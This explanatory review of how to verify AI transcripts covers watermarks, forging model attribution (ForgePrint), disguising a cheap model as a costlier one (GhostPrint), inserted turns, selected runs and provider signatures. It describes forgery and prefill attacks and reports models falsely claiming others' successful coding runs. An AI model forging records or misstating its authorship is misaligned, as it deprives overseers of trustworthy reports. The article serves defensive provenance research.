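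*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes where OpenAI applies its textGrain watermark, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* covers access to the detector. API customers have to opt in, so most evaluation logs of GPT models may carry no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that Google has published code for its SynthID-Text watermark, but that people can't use it to check text from Gemini without Google's key.

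The checker depends on the provider, as with replaying a closed model. In all three cases, the provider holds the key, sets the threshold and decides who gets access.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026. The Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. United Nations University notes that the Code's glossary excludes text under 200 tokens, so even a company that follows the Code fully may leave short chat replies unmarked.

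These rules are meant to help people recognize AI-generated content. The marks that providers have adopted to comply with them don't identify the exact model or preserve the conversation. The EU also has a separate, narrower duty to label AI-generated text for readers. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally applies only to published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it.

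California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect in August 2026, requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio. The act doesn't cover text, and the US has no federal watermarking requirement, according to the policy institute CEPA. A provider that serves only American users can therefore leave its text unmarked.

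## Rewriting text so that it is attributed to another model

Style classifiers usually identify the source of an ordinary text, but a forger who expects a checker to use one can rewrite the text first. In one study from 2026, a small rewriting model made classifiers attribute 61% of texts to a model the attacker had chosen. In another, researchers trained weak models to pass identity tests as stronger ones, and one of them passed slightly more often than the real model. Both attacks work best against the kind of test they were designed to beat, so checkers can still defend against them to some extent.

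### Hiding the source and choosing a new one

Someone who forges a transcript needs the classifier to attribute it to one particular model, while someone who passes off a model's essay as their own only needs the classifier to get the source wrong. With five candidate models, four of the five possible answers hide the source, but only one makes the forgery succeed. Forging a watermark differs from removing one in the same way.

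Rewriting text hides its source fairly well. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) describes a classifier that used word counts to identify which of seven models wrote a passage, with 98.7% accuracy. Translating the passages into another language and back lowered accuracy only to 96.7%, but paraphrasing them lowered it to 53.1% and changing their style lowered it to 29.0%. Guessing would be right at most about 14% of the time.

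Sun and colleagues' classifier coped much better with paraphrases, perhaps because it had learned from paraphrased text.

These drops in accuracy show that rewriting removes evidence of the true source, but not that the rewritten text resembles the output of any other particular model.

### ForgePrint

In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small commercial versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarize the same documents. They then tried to rewrite each summary so that classifiers would attribute it to one of the other three models, which gives 12 combinations of source and target. The tests used 200 each of news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles.

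In the ForgePrint system, the attacker first trains a classifier as a stand-in for the checker's. A large model proposes rewrites, and the stand-in picks those that look most like the target model's writing. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters then learns from these choices to produce a rewrite in one pass. Its training also rewards keeping the facts.

Yuan and colleagues tested the rewritten summaries on four other classifiers, which were trained on different documents and never queried by the attack. These classifiers were 85.9% accurate on unmodified summaries. They attributed the rewritten summaries to the chosen target 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best of six earlier methods.

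The last two columns of the table are likelihood ratios calculated from the study's averages.

| Documents | Accuracy on unmodified summaries | Rewrites attributed to the target | Ratio against another model's ordinary summary | Ratio against a ForgePrint rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86.5% | 70.2% | 19 | 1.2 |
| Scientific papers | 96.6% | 47.2% | 84 | 2.0 |
| Chat conversations | 75.9% | 58.5% | 9 | 1.3 |
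| How-to articles | 84.5% | 67.4% | 16 | 1.3 |

An attribution to the named model that would be strong evidence against an honest mix-up is therefore very weak evidence against this kind of forgery. For a news summary, it would raise the probability that the named model wrote the text from 50% to only 55%.

The study also shows that measuring only how often rewrites hide the source model is misleading. An earlier paraphraser that isn't told the target hid the source 61.3% of the time, but its rewrites were attributed to the target only 20.4% of the time. That is about a third of the rewrites that hid the source, as expected by chance with three possible wrong labels. ForgePrint hid the source 85.7% of the time, and about 71% of those rewrites were attributed to the target. In one failure, ForgePrint rewrote Claude's summary of a physics paper to look like Gemini's, but three classifiers attributed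 it to GPT and the fourth to Grok.

Claude was the hardest model to imitate. Rewrites aimed at it succeeded 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 64% to 70% for the other models. The rate for Claude was 70% on news but only 5% on scientific papers. Formatting may be part of the reason, since Claude's summary of the physics paper has a heading and a numbered list, while ForgePrint's editing instructions came from news summaries.

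A forger is likely to start with an open model, which is cheap and leaves no records with a provider. Yuan and colleagues trained ForgePrint further on summaries by Gemma 4 26B, an open model. Classifiers then attributed 68.3% of its rewrites to the chosen commercial model, even though Gemma was also one of their options. Rewriting 1,000 summaries costs an estimated 1.2 cents on a rented consumer graphics card.

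Rewriting also damages the content. A separate language model compared 720 news rewrites from each system with the original articles. It rated 37% of the small model's rewrites faithful, compared with 75% for the larger, slower system used to train it. About 26% of the small model's rewrites were both faithful and attributed to the target, compared with 40% for the larger system. No person checked the rewrites, so these figures are rough.

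A forger inventing a conversation may not mind if rewriting loses a few details. But if an order number, a date and a refund policy have to stay consistent over many turns, the forger would have to check every rewrite and probably redo many of them.

### GhostPrint

ForgePrint disguises text after a model has written it. A provider that secretly serves a cheap model could instead train that model to write like the expensive one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes one such attack, called GhostPrint. It assumes the provider knows which test the customer will run and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

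They fine-tuned three small open models to imitate larger models from the same families. Each cell below shows how often a test accepted the small model as the larger one, before and after this training. The figure in parentheses is how often the test accepted the real larger model.

| Imitation | LLMmap | Style classifier | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7.2% → 58.5% (98.8%) | 6.7% → 23.3% (100%) |
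| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7.4% → 71.3% (98.6%) | 33.3% → 40.0% (96.7%) |
| Phi-3-mini as Phi-3-medium | 6% → 80% (91%) | 28.8% → 64.0% (77.2%) | 43.3% → 60.0% (96.7%) |

LLMmap accepted the fake Gemma 7B three percentage points more often than the real one. With 100 test questions, that gap could easily be chance, but LLMmap clearly couldn't tell the two apart. Simply asking the small model to rewrite its answers worked much less well, and LLMmap accepted the results 0% to 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues adapted this method from *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025), whose prompts ask a model to disguise which model wrote an answer.

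The table makes GhostPrint look stronger than any single fake model was, because Zhang and colleagues trained six versions for each family and reported the best result on each test. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the style classifier only 31.2% of the time and Model Equality Testing 13.3% of the time. A combined version trained against all three tests passed them 86.0%, 54.8% and 16.7% of the time, respectively. If those results were independent, it would pass all three only about 8% of the time. A customer who runs several different tests is therefore much harder to fool.

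Imitating a different family was also much harder on LLMmap, which accepted Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B in none of the trials and Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B in 6%. The style classifier accepted both imitations over 95% of the time. It was trained to distinguish only two models. When those models are very different, a few obvious habits may be enough to tell them apart, so copying those habits may be enough to pass.

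GhostPrint doesn't make the small model more capable. The fake Gemma 7B solved 8.7% of a set of school math problems, while the real one solved 49.6%, so new problems of that kind would expose the fake quickly. But the gap for Phi-3 was much smaller, with the fake solving 78.0% and the real model 85.5%.

### Why an imperfect imitation can pass

GhostPrint uses a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to some of them. The correction can change the model's behavior in only a limited number of independent directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two models differ in more directions than the correction can cover, some inputs will always produce different results.

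Suppose two models differ in ten independent ways and the correction can fix four of them. A checker who could try every input would always find the other six, but a real test has a limited range of questions. If its questions involve only three of the differences, the provider can fix those three and pass. The same is true if the questions are varied but the classifier measures only three features of the answers.

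The proofs cover a single layer of the network, so they don't guarantee that a whole model can pass or fail a given test. They also depend on how varied the questions are, and don't establish how many questions a checker needs. They do suggest that asking different types of questions, or measuring more features of the answers, may help more than asking many more questions of the same type.

### Defenses with some evidence behind them

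One defense is to use questions the provider hasn't trained the model on. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the tool it picks when several would do the same job, such as three calendar programs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to copy the choices of Qwen2.5 7B in 48 situations. The smaller model passed a test on those situations (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013).

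They also told cheaper GPT models to imitate more expensive ones, even giving them examples of the expensive models' choices. The test rejected the imitations every time, and the cheaper models' choices were further from the target's when they had examples than when they had no instructions.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the fine-tuning result comes from one pair of small models. GhostPrint's models also faced new questions in their tests but often passed. They had trained on far more examples (640 LLMmap questions instead of 48 tool choices), and the new questions were of the same type. Keeping the exact questions secret may therefore not be enough if the provider can train its model on similar ones. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions that are easy to replace. It asks a service questions near the limits of the model's knowledge and compares the answers with stored ones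 from the official API.

Secret questions are also of little use if a provider can recognize them and send them to the real model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding agents in *CertClaim*. Given ten leaked tests, a simple classifier recognized at least 99.6% of tests built from invented programming tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other traffic. When the tests used real issues from the same software projects that ordinary requests came from, it recognized at most 1.1%, about the rate expected by chance.

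Larger samples help against GhostPrint. The Model Equality Testing results in the table came from only ten completions of one prompt. With 1,000 completions, the test rejected every fake model. Zhang and colleagues consider that impractical for frequent use, but an evaluator about to publish results could probably run it once. Wang and colleagues say their own 1,000-query test costs well under a dollar.

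Larger samples can make a test wrongly flag honest providers more often. A provider may legitimately change a system prompt or turn off reasoning, which changes the answers without changing the model. Lu and colleagues compared honest services that used such settings with a single reference configuration. As the test grew from one batch of tasks to four, the average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0%, because more data made a real but harmless difference easier to detect. When they compared each service with every permitted configuration, the rate stayed at or below 3.9%.

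The same problem affects the tests with replaceable questions. In trials by Lu and colleagues, AgentProv wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration, and KBF flagged an honest Qwen service in 67.5% of tests when the service used its "thinking" preset. Their own method, CertClaim, combines several types of evidence and had an average AUC of 0.992. They tested it against services that evade detection by choosing favorable settings and sending some requests to the real model, so its resistance to a model trained to imitate the target is still unknown.

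A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily harder to fool. On news, the most accurate of the four classifiers in the ForgePrint study, DeBERTa, was also the hardest to fool, attributing 61.0% of rewrites to the target. But the least accurate, which used only word frequencies, was the second hardest to fool, at 65.3%. The other two, both neural networks, attributed 76.3% and 78.1% of rewrites to the target. One of these had the same design as the attacker's stand-in, which may have made it easier to fool.

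Nobody has yet published a test of classifiers retrained on ForgePrint's output. The closest evidence comes from adding a fifth label to the classifiers. With "human" as the fifth label, 70.4% of the news rewrites passed as the target. The share fell to 41.4% with Gemma as the fifth label and to 48.0% with Qwen. Apparently, many rewrites resembled an open model's output, and the classifiers could detect this once they had a suitable label. The label didn't have to match the model that did the rewriting, since a Qwen label also caught many rewrites by a Gemma model.

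The extra training on Gemma's summaries largely overcame this defense, and ForgePrint kept most of its success on the original task. A checker who retrains a classifier should therefore expect forgers to adapt, and keeping the new classifier private helps.

### What the attacks haven't been tested on

ForgePrint's targets were short summaries, and GhostPrint was tested on separate questions and answers. A long agent log would be harder to forge convincingly because rewriting the model's messages doesn't change the order of its actions. Oderinwale's classifier could usually identify coding agents from that order. A forger would also have to change the actions and make the tool results match them.

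Some texts allow little choice of wording, which leaves few places where a rewriter could add Claude's habits or a classifier could detect them. An example is a message that refuses a refund on order 4471 because 41 days have passed.

The classifiers in the ForgePrint study also learned directly from labeled texts. Likelihood-based methods such as ATLAS might be harder to fool because they score every token. Yuan and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 1.6 times as high for rewrites of Gemma's summaries as for the originals. That is about 0.47 nats more surprise per token. If perplexity under the target model rose by as much, a likelihood test could probably detect the rewrites in a few thousand tokens or fewer. But an attacker could also train against likelihood, which neither study tested.

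Replaying the text with the model's weights should be the hardest check to pass. When a record includes a trustworthy seed, Token-DiFR can detect text generated with a different seed, even if a perfect copy of the model wrote it, so imitating the model's style wouldn't help. But outsiders can't run this check on closed models such as Claude.

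## Inserted turns, missing context and selected runs

A forger doesn't need to imitate a model if the model will write the desired text itself. The hardest false record to detect contains only real output, published without the instruction that produced it. Other misleading records contain inserted turns, leave out messages, or show one unusual run out of many. Most of the tests described so far check who wrote the words, so even a correct result can leave readers with a false picture of what happened.

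### Real output under a hidden instruction

For example, the bicycle shop transcript shows the 30-day rule, but the real system prompt told the model to refund everyone. The model wrote every word of its messages, including the promise of a refund on day 41.

A transcript published with a false system prompt can still pass tests of which model wrote it. A style classifier would probably identify the right model. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, generated 240,000 conversations with six models under 40 system prompts. Their classifier used word and character patterns to identify the model from a few turns with 98% accuracy. A watermark detector would also find the provider's watermark, because the model generated the text. If the model were tested on recognizing its own writing, a positive result would be correct.

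White and colleagues also built a test that compares two conversations and estimates whether the same model produced both under the same system prompt. A checker could run the named model with the published prompt and compare the new conversations with the disputed one. On prompts that weren't in its training data, the test had an AUC of 0.77 for a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. For a single disputed chat, 0.77 is the more relevant figure. The prompts in the study changed a model's role or how much it wrote, which affects every message. An instruction that matters only when someone asks for a refund would probably be harder to detect.

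### When replay reveals the missing instruction

If a log omits an instruction the model was given, the recorded reply can look improbable in a replay. Suppose the model grants a late refund in 1% of runs under the 30-day rule and in 99% of runs with the omitted instruction. The refund is then 99 times as likely with that instruction as in a single run without it.

But someone who ran the honest prompt 100 times would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one late refund. Against that alternative, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. The replay shows that the refund was unusual in the published context, but not whether an instruction is missing or someone reran the prompt until they got a rare answer.

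A checker who obtains the true context, for example from the provider's records, can score the reply in both the true and published contexts and see which fits. Without the true context, the checker needs to replay the run using a trustworthy seed that was fixed beforehand. A reply generated in a different context should then soon stop matching the replay. If the record's author can choose the seed afterwards, they need only about 100 attempts on average to find one that makes the model grant the refund under the published rule, and that record will pass.

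### Deleted messages

A deletion from the middle of a conversation is easiest to detect when later messages refer to the missing one. Suppose someone deletes a message in which the customer said that the shop's manager had promised a refund. If the model's reply begins "Since the manager has approved this", the gap is obvious. If it says only "Your refund is on its way", a replay would show that the reply was improbable, but not why.

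The account's owner may not know that messages are missing. According to MITRE, many chat apps load a chat's history only when the user opens it, so an intruder's changes to an ongoing chat can go unnoticed. The owner could therefore share an altered history in good faith.

Agent logs have the same weakness, because a watermark spread over a whole run can survive the deletion of one step. In *TrajMark*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) had coding agents add extra actions during a run. These actions commit to the steps around them, which exposed between 95.5% and 100% of single edits. The method works only if the developer sets it up before the run.

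### One run chosen from many

Selecting a run requires no editing, and repeating a test makes rare behavior easy to find. A behavior with a 1% chance per run has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs.

| Chance per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

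Selection also changes what a transcript shows about the model's usual behavior. Suppose readers want to know whether a model misbehaves in half of its runs or in only 1%. If the evaluator chose a single run in advance and it shows misbehavior, the transcript favors the higher rate by 50 to 1. If the evaluator ran the test 100 times and published a bad run, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1, because at least one bad run was likely at either rate.

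Reporting only selected runs can also inflate scores. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 independent test items, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. A vendor who runs the test ten times and reports the best result will report about 77% on average.

Selecting one message at a time makes an unlikely conversation even easier to get. Suppose a user wants ten replies in a row that each have a 10% chance. A single run would produce all ten with a probability of one in ten billion. But a user who regenerates each reply until the right one appears needs only about 100 calls to the model, and the model will still have written every reply in the exact context shown.

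Fixing a seed in advance doesn't help if the evaluator fixed 100 seeds and published one result. Readers need to know how many runs there were and how the evaluator chose which to show. Knowing that a behavior appeared in one run out of 100 is much more informative than seeing the transcript alone, since it puts the behavior's true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4% with 95% confidence.

### Whether models notice inserted turns

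A checker who suspects someone inserted a turn can send the conversation to the named model and ask whether it wrote its earlier messages. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games, so that a model couldn't recognize an insertion just because it was harmful. They kept only questions the model answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They inserted text arguing for the opposite answer, let the model continue, and asked whether anyone had tampered with its earlier output.

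| Inserted text | Share that Opus 4.5 flagged | What a 50% suspicion becomes if Opus flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 40% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 39% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 48% |

Opus flagged none of the untampered conversations, so a flag was strong evidence of tampering in this experiment. The absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a conversation was genuine, because Opus missed some insertions, especially complete earlier turns. Callers can still insert such turns with newer Claude models.

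When Opus could reason first or had a description of how insertion works, its balanced accuracy on complete earlier turns rose from near chance to about 70%. Other models missed even absurd insertions. When the researchers had the inserted text rewritten in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of it and DeepSeek V3 flagged none.

A model may also accept an inserted turn as its own mistake. In one test, the researchers inserted a turn in which Opus appeared to say that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus reversed that answer and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." A reader would naturally take this as confirmation that Opus had written the earlier turn.

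In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, in versions with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced, for a total of 2,772 items. Each model rated how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, at 0.80, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing. These figures exclude 198 items with obviously off-topic insertions. Because the conversations came from public datasets, the models had to find a turn that didn't match the others but didn't need to recognize their own writing, so a checker could use any capable model.

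Opus 4.6 was poor at identifying which sentences had been replaced, with an F1 score of 12%. The researchers had replaced the whole turn, so a model could have scored 100% by listing every sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged that one turn came from another source but listed only one of its 13 sentences.

When the researchers told the models to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a reply with a passage about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but ignored the passage when told to continue. So a model continuing normally is almost no evidence that its earlier turns are genuine. The paper includes an example of Opus 4.5 objecting to an inserted turn without being asked, but calls it "cherry-picked"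 and reports that such objections are rare.

### Success, wording and hidden tags

Wang and colleagues also asked models about complete records, including some the models had produced themselves. The table shows balanced accuracy for four versions of the question. Guessing gets 50%.

| Model and type of record | Mentions insertion | Doesn't mention it | Asks for reasoning | Explains insertion in detail |
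|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding runs | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Opus 4.6, coding runs | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, coding runs | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Opus 4.5, chats | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Opus 4.6, chats | 49.8% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2, chats | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

With the first version, Opus 4.5 did well on coding runs and close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A wording that works for one model or type of record may not work for another.

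Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim runs as their own if the runs had succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a coding run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test, it claimed the run and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all coding runs, including most of its own successful ones, so its denials are weak evidence that another model did the work.

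The software that stores a log can also affect a model's answers about authorship. When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added an identifying tag to GPT-5.2's messages. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the model receiving the conversation could see it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes gave it as a reason for denying authorship. Keeping the tags instead of removing them changed Opus's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on coding runs, though there were only 47 of those. A checker should therefore examine the raw API request before relying on a model's answer.

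### Disowning a text because it is harmful

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied insertions that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts where the insertion had changed whether the model refused. They then asked each model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the manipulated answers.

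These models disowned about three quarters of the manipulated answers, but that doesn't show they did better than Opus 4.5, because the two studies measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared harmful answers with ordinary ones, which were mostly refusals, so a model could do well by disowning anything harmful. The study doesn't test whether a model would also disown a harmful answer it really wrote, which is what someone checking a shocking transcript needs to know.

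Several results suggest that harmfulness was the main cue. When Nguyen and colleagues altered six models to suppress the internal signal associated with refusal, the difference between how often the models claimed manipulated and ordinary answers almost disappeared. The Qwen models they tested with harmless insertions also showed almost no difference, although the Gemma models still did. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models denied it almost every time, whether or not someone had.

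Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with transcripts of AI agents misbehaving. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus's own misbehavior, so they couldn't measure a false positive rate.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models sometimes use a better cue than harmfulness for spotting inserted turns. When a researcher inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's answer, the model normally called it an accident. When the researcher also added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently comparing the word with its own earlier internal state. But the paper calls such abilities highly unreliable, and an inserted turn that suits the conversation might pass the same comparison.

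### Finding the inserted parts

A checker can also look for inserted parts by their style. A single score for the whole text is of little use here, because a classifier can correctly identify the main author and miss the inserted parts. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a classifier identified with 81.4% accuracy which of eight models had written a text. The classifier still identified the original model 77.9% of the time after another model had paraphrased about a third of the sentences.

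Scoring each turn separately avoids this problem when someone has inserted complete turns, since the record shows where each turn begins and ends. But short turns contain little evidence. Modarres and colleagues also measured accuracy by length on texts that another model had completely paraphrased, with formatting and punctuation removed. The classifier was wrong 73% to 78% of the time with 50 words and about half the time with the full response, compared with 87.5% for guessing. Accuracy was higher on unaltered text.

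If someone has edited part of a turn, the checker also has to find where the edit begins and ends. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, give each sentence a score for how machine-written it looks, then search for places where the average score changes. For each possible boundary, the basic version of their method computes

C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × |m₁ − m₂|

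where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences before and after the boundary, and m₁ and m₂ are their average scores. In an invented example, five sentences score 0.2 and the next three score 0.8. C is 0.82 at the true boundary and 0.64 one sentence earlier, so the method picks the right place. If only the last of the eight sentences scores 0.8, C at the true boundary is 0.56, and random variation could more easily hide the change. A second version gives longer sentences more weight because their scores are more reliable.

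Li and colleagues tested the methods on texts with one boundary between human and AI writing. They slid a window along each text and measured how often a method put the wrong number of boundaries in the window. The weighted version had an error rate of 0.10 on news and 0.28 on stories. Judging each sentence separately had error rates of 0.70 and 0.91, and produced about 7 extra boundaries per news article and 12 per story. The AI model that had done the rewriting was also asked to find the boundary, and its error rate was about 0.6 on both.

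Long records are harder to check. A detector in *LLMTrace* (2025) found 84% of the AI-written passages in texts of up to 200 words, but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. About 95% of the passages it reported were correct at either length, so a positive result was still useful in a long text, but a negative result was weak evidence that the text contained no AI writing. In *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024), texts with the shortest segments were the hardest. If a detector misses a boundary, it gives sentences by two authors the same label, so some of them will be labeled wrongly.

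All three studies separate human from AI writing. Finding where one model's text ends and another's begins is probably harder, because models write more like each other than like people. None of these methods would detect the simplest edit to the refund conversation, changing "can't" to "can".

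## Signatures, attestation and proofs made at generation time

If a message carried a digital signature, changing "can't" to "can" would make the signature invalid. But someone has to sign the message when the model generates it, so this evidence isn't available for old transcripts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attach encrypted data to their models' reasoning, though only the companies can check it. Similar evidence can come from a third party that joins the connection, from the server's hardware or from a mathematical proof. These methods can show that nobody altered a record, but not that it is typical of the model.

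### What a provider's signature would cover

A provider makes a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To sign a record, the provider runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, and signs the hash. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. To check the signature, a reader hashes the record again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the new hash.

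A useful signature would cover the exact model version, the settings, the full input, the output and the time. In the bicycle shop example, the evaluator's software makes two requests, so the provider would sign twice. The first signature would cover the system prompt and the customer's message as input, and the tool call as output. The second would cover all of that plus the tool result, which shows a purchase 41 days ago, as input, and the refusal as output. If someone later changed 41 to 12 or replaced the system prompt, the second signature would fail verification.

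The provider signs whatever input it receives, so the signature is valid even if the evaluator's software sent a false tool result. It is also valid if the caller wrote an assistant turn by hand, because that turn reaches the provider as input. A checker should therefore require a separate signature for each assistant turn, with that turn as the output. The checker also has to trust the provider to name the right model and keep its private key safe.

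The major providers' ordinary API responses don't seem to include such a signature. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) shows a complete response object with an identifier, a creation time and an exact model version, but no signature, so anyone could type a similar object.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Anthropic's API returns each block of reasoning with a field called "signature", which, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the caller sends the block back in a later request, the API uses the field to verify that Claude generated it. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items have a similar purpose. For customers who don't let it store data, OpenAI decrypts the items in memory, uses them for the next response and discards them. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes encrypted blocks that callers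 of Gemini 3 models must send back during tool use, or the API rejects the request.

Anthropic's "signature" field is probably not a digital signature. In 2026, a cryptographer tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's encrypted reasoning blocks for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. Both companies appeared to use authenticated encryption, where the same secret key creates and checks a block. A provider can't share that key with outsiders, because anyone who has it can forge blocks.

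In the tests, both companies also accepted unmodified blocks from other conversations and even other accounts. In one case, GPT-5.5 printed a social security number after receiving a reasoning block from a different account, although nothing else in the conversation mentioned the number. At the time, a forger could therefore have put a genuine block in an invented conversation.

### Testing a transcript with Anthropic's prefix check

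Anthropic has since made it harder to move blocks between conversations. Its support article *Preserved thinking* describes a "prefix check", which compares the system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages with those that originally preceded the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or drops the block. The check is meant to prevent distillation. According to the article, a user who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning, which could then help to train another model.

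The documented rules suggest that a checker could also use the prefix check to test a transcript:

1. Get the raw log, including the encrypted blocks.
2. Send the recorded conversation to a model that runs the check, with a new user message at the end.
3. See whether the API accepts the blocks, reports a mismatch or drops them.

The prefix check could expose a log published with a false system prompt, which style classifiers and watermark detectors miss. If the bicycle shop's real prompt told Claude to refund everyone but the log shows the 30-day rule, the check should fail. However, Anthropic doesn't offer the check as a way to verify transcripts and could change the rules at any time.

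Who can run this test depends on the model:

| Model that produced the block | Accounts where Anthropic enforces the prefix check | Accounts where the block works |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | The original account and linked ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | The original account and linked ones |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Other accounts too |

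An outsider with a new account could probably test an Opus 5.5 log. For a Fable 5.2 log, the checker would need access to the original account, which may belong to the person whose honesty is in question. If the checker uses an unrelated account, the API drops the block without an error. The API can also drop a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing, so a dropped block isn't evidence of forgery.

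The blocks also contain some evidence of which model produced them. Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from any Claude Fable or Mythos model. If a log names Fable 5.2 but Opus 5.5 accepts its blocks, the log names the wrong model.

Several kinds of false record would pass the check. The last answer comes after the last reasoning block, so someone could change the refusal to a promise of a refund without affecting the result. A caller could also invent an earlier assistant turn and then have the model generate a genuine block after it. The check would show that the model received this history, but not that Claude wrote it. An assistant turn without a reasoning block isn't suspicious in itself, because callers may often leave out blocks from earlier turns.

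The readable reasoning in a log is even less reliable. By default, recent Claude models return it as an empty field, and the API ignores any text that a caller puts there. A forger could type "I'll cheat this customer" into the field, and the encrypted block would still be valid. When a caller asks for readable reasoning, a different model writes a summary, so a quotation from it isn't in Claude's own words.

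### Share links and provider logs

A share link is better evidence than a screenshot because the provider's own website displays the conversation. The checker should open the link personally and, as OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises, make sure it leads to chatgpt.com. The checker then has to trust only the provider and the web connection.

But the page may not show everything the model saw. A ChatGPT user can share one response without the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, a public link to a Claude chat doesn't include attached files. Anthropic also hides the raw data that Claude retrieves through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. If a customer uploaded a forged receipt, readers might see Claude approve a late refund but not see the receipt behind the approval.

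The creator of a public Claude link or a personal ChatGPT link can also update the snapshot to include later messages, or turn the link off. A checker should therefore save a copy immediately, preferably with an archiving service that records the date. The checker can also continue a shared ChatGPT conversation, which creates a copy in their own account that remains if the creator deletes the link. Claude's public links are view-only.

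If there is no link, the provider may be able to look up the conversation in its own records, but this isn't possible for every customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that for eligible API customers, the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. For these customers, OpenAI treats the setting that stores responses as off, even if a request sets it to on. A signature would suit them well because they could keep the signed record and the provider wouldn't need to keep anything.

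### Hash chains

An evaluator can protect a log from later changes without the provider's help by publishing a hash of it. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

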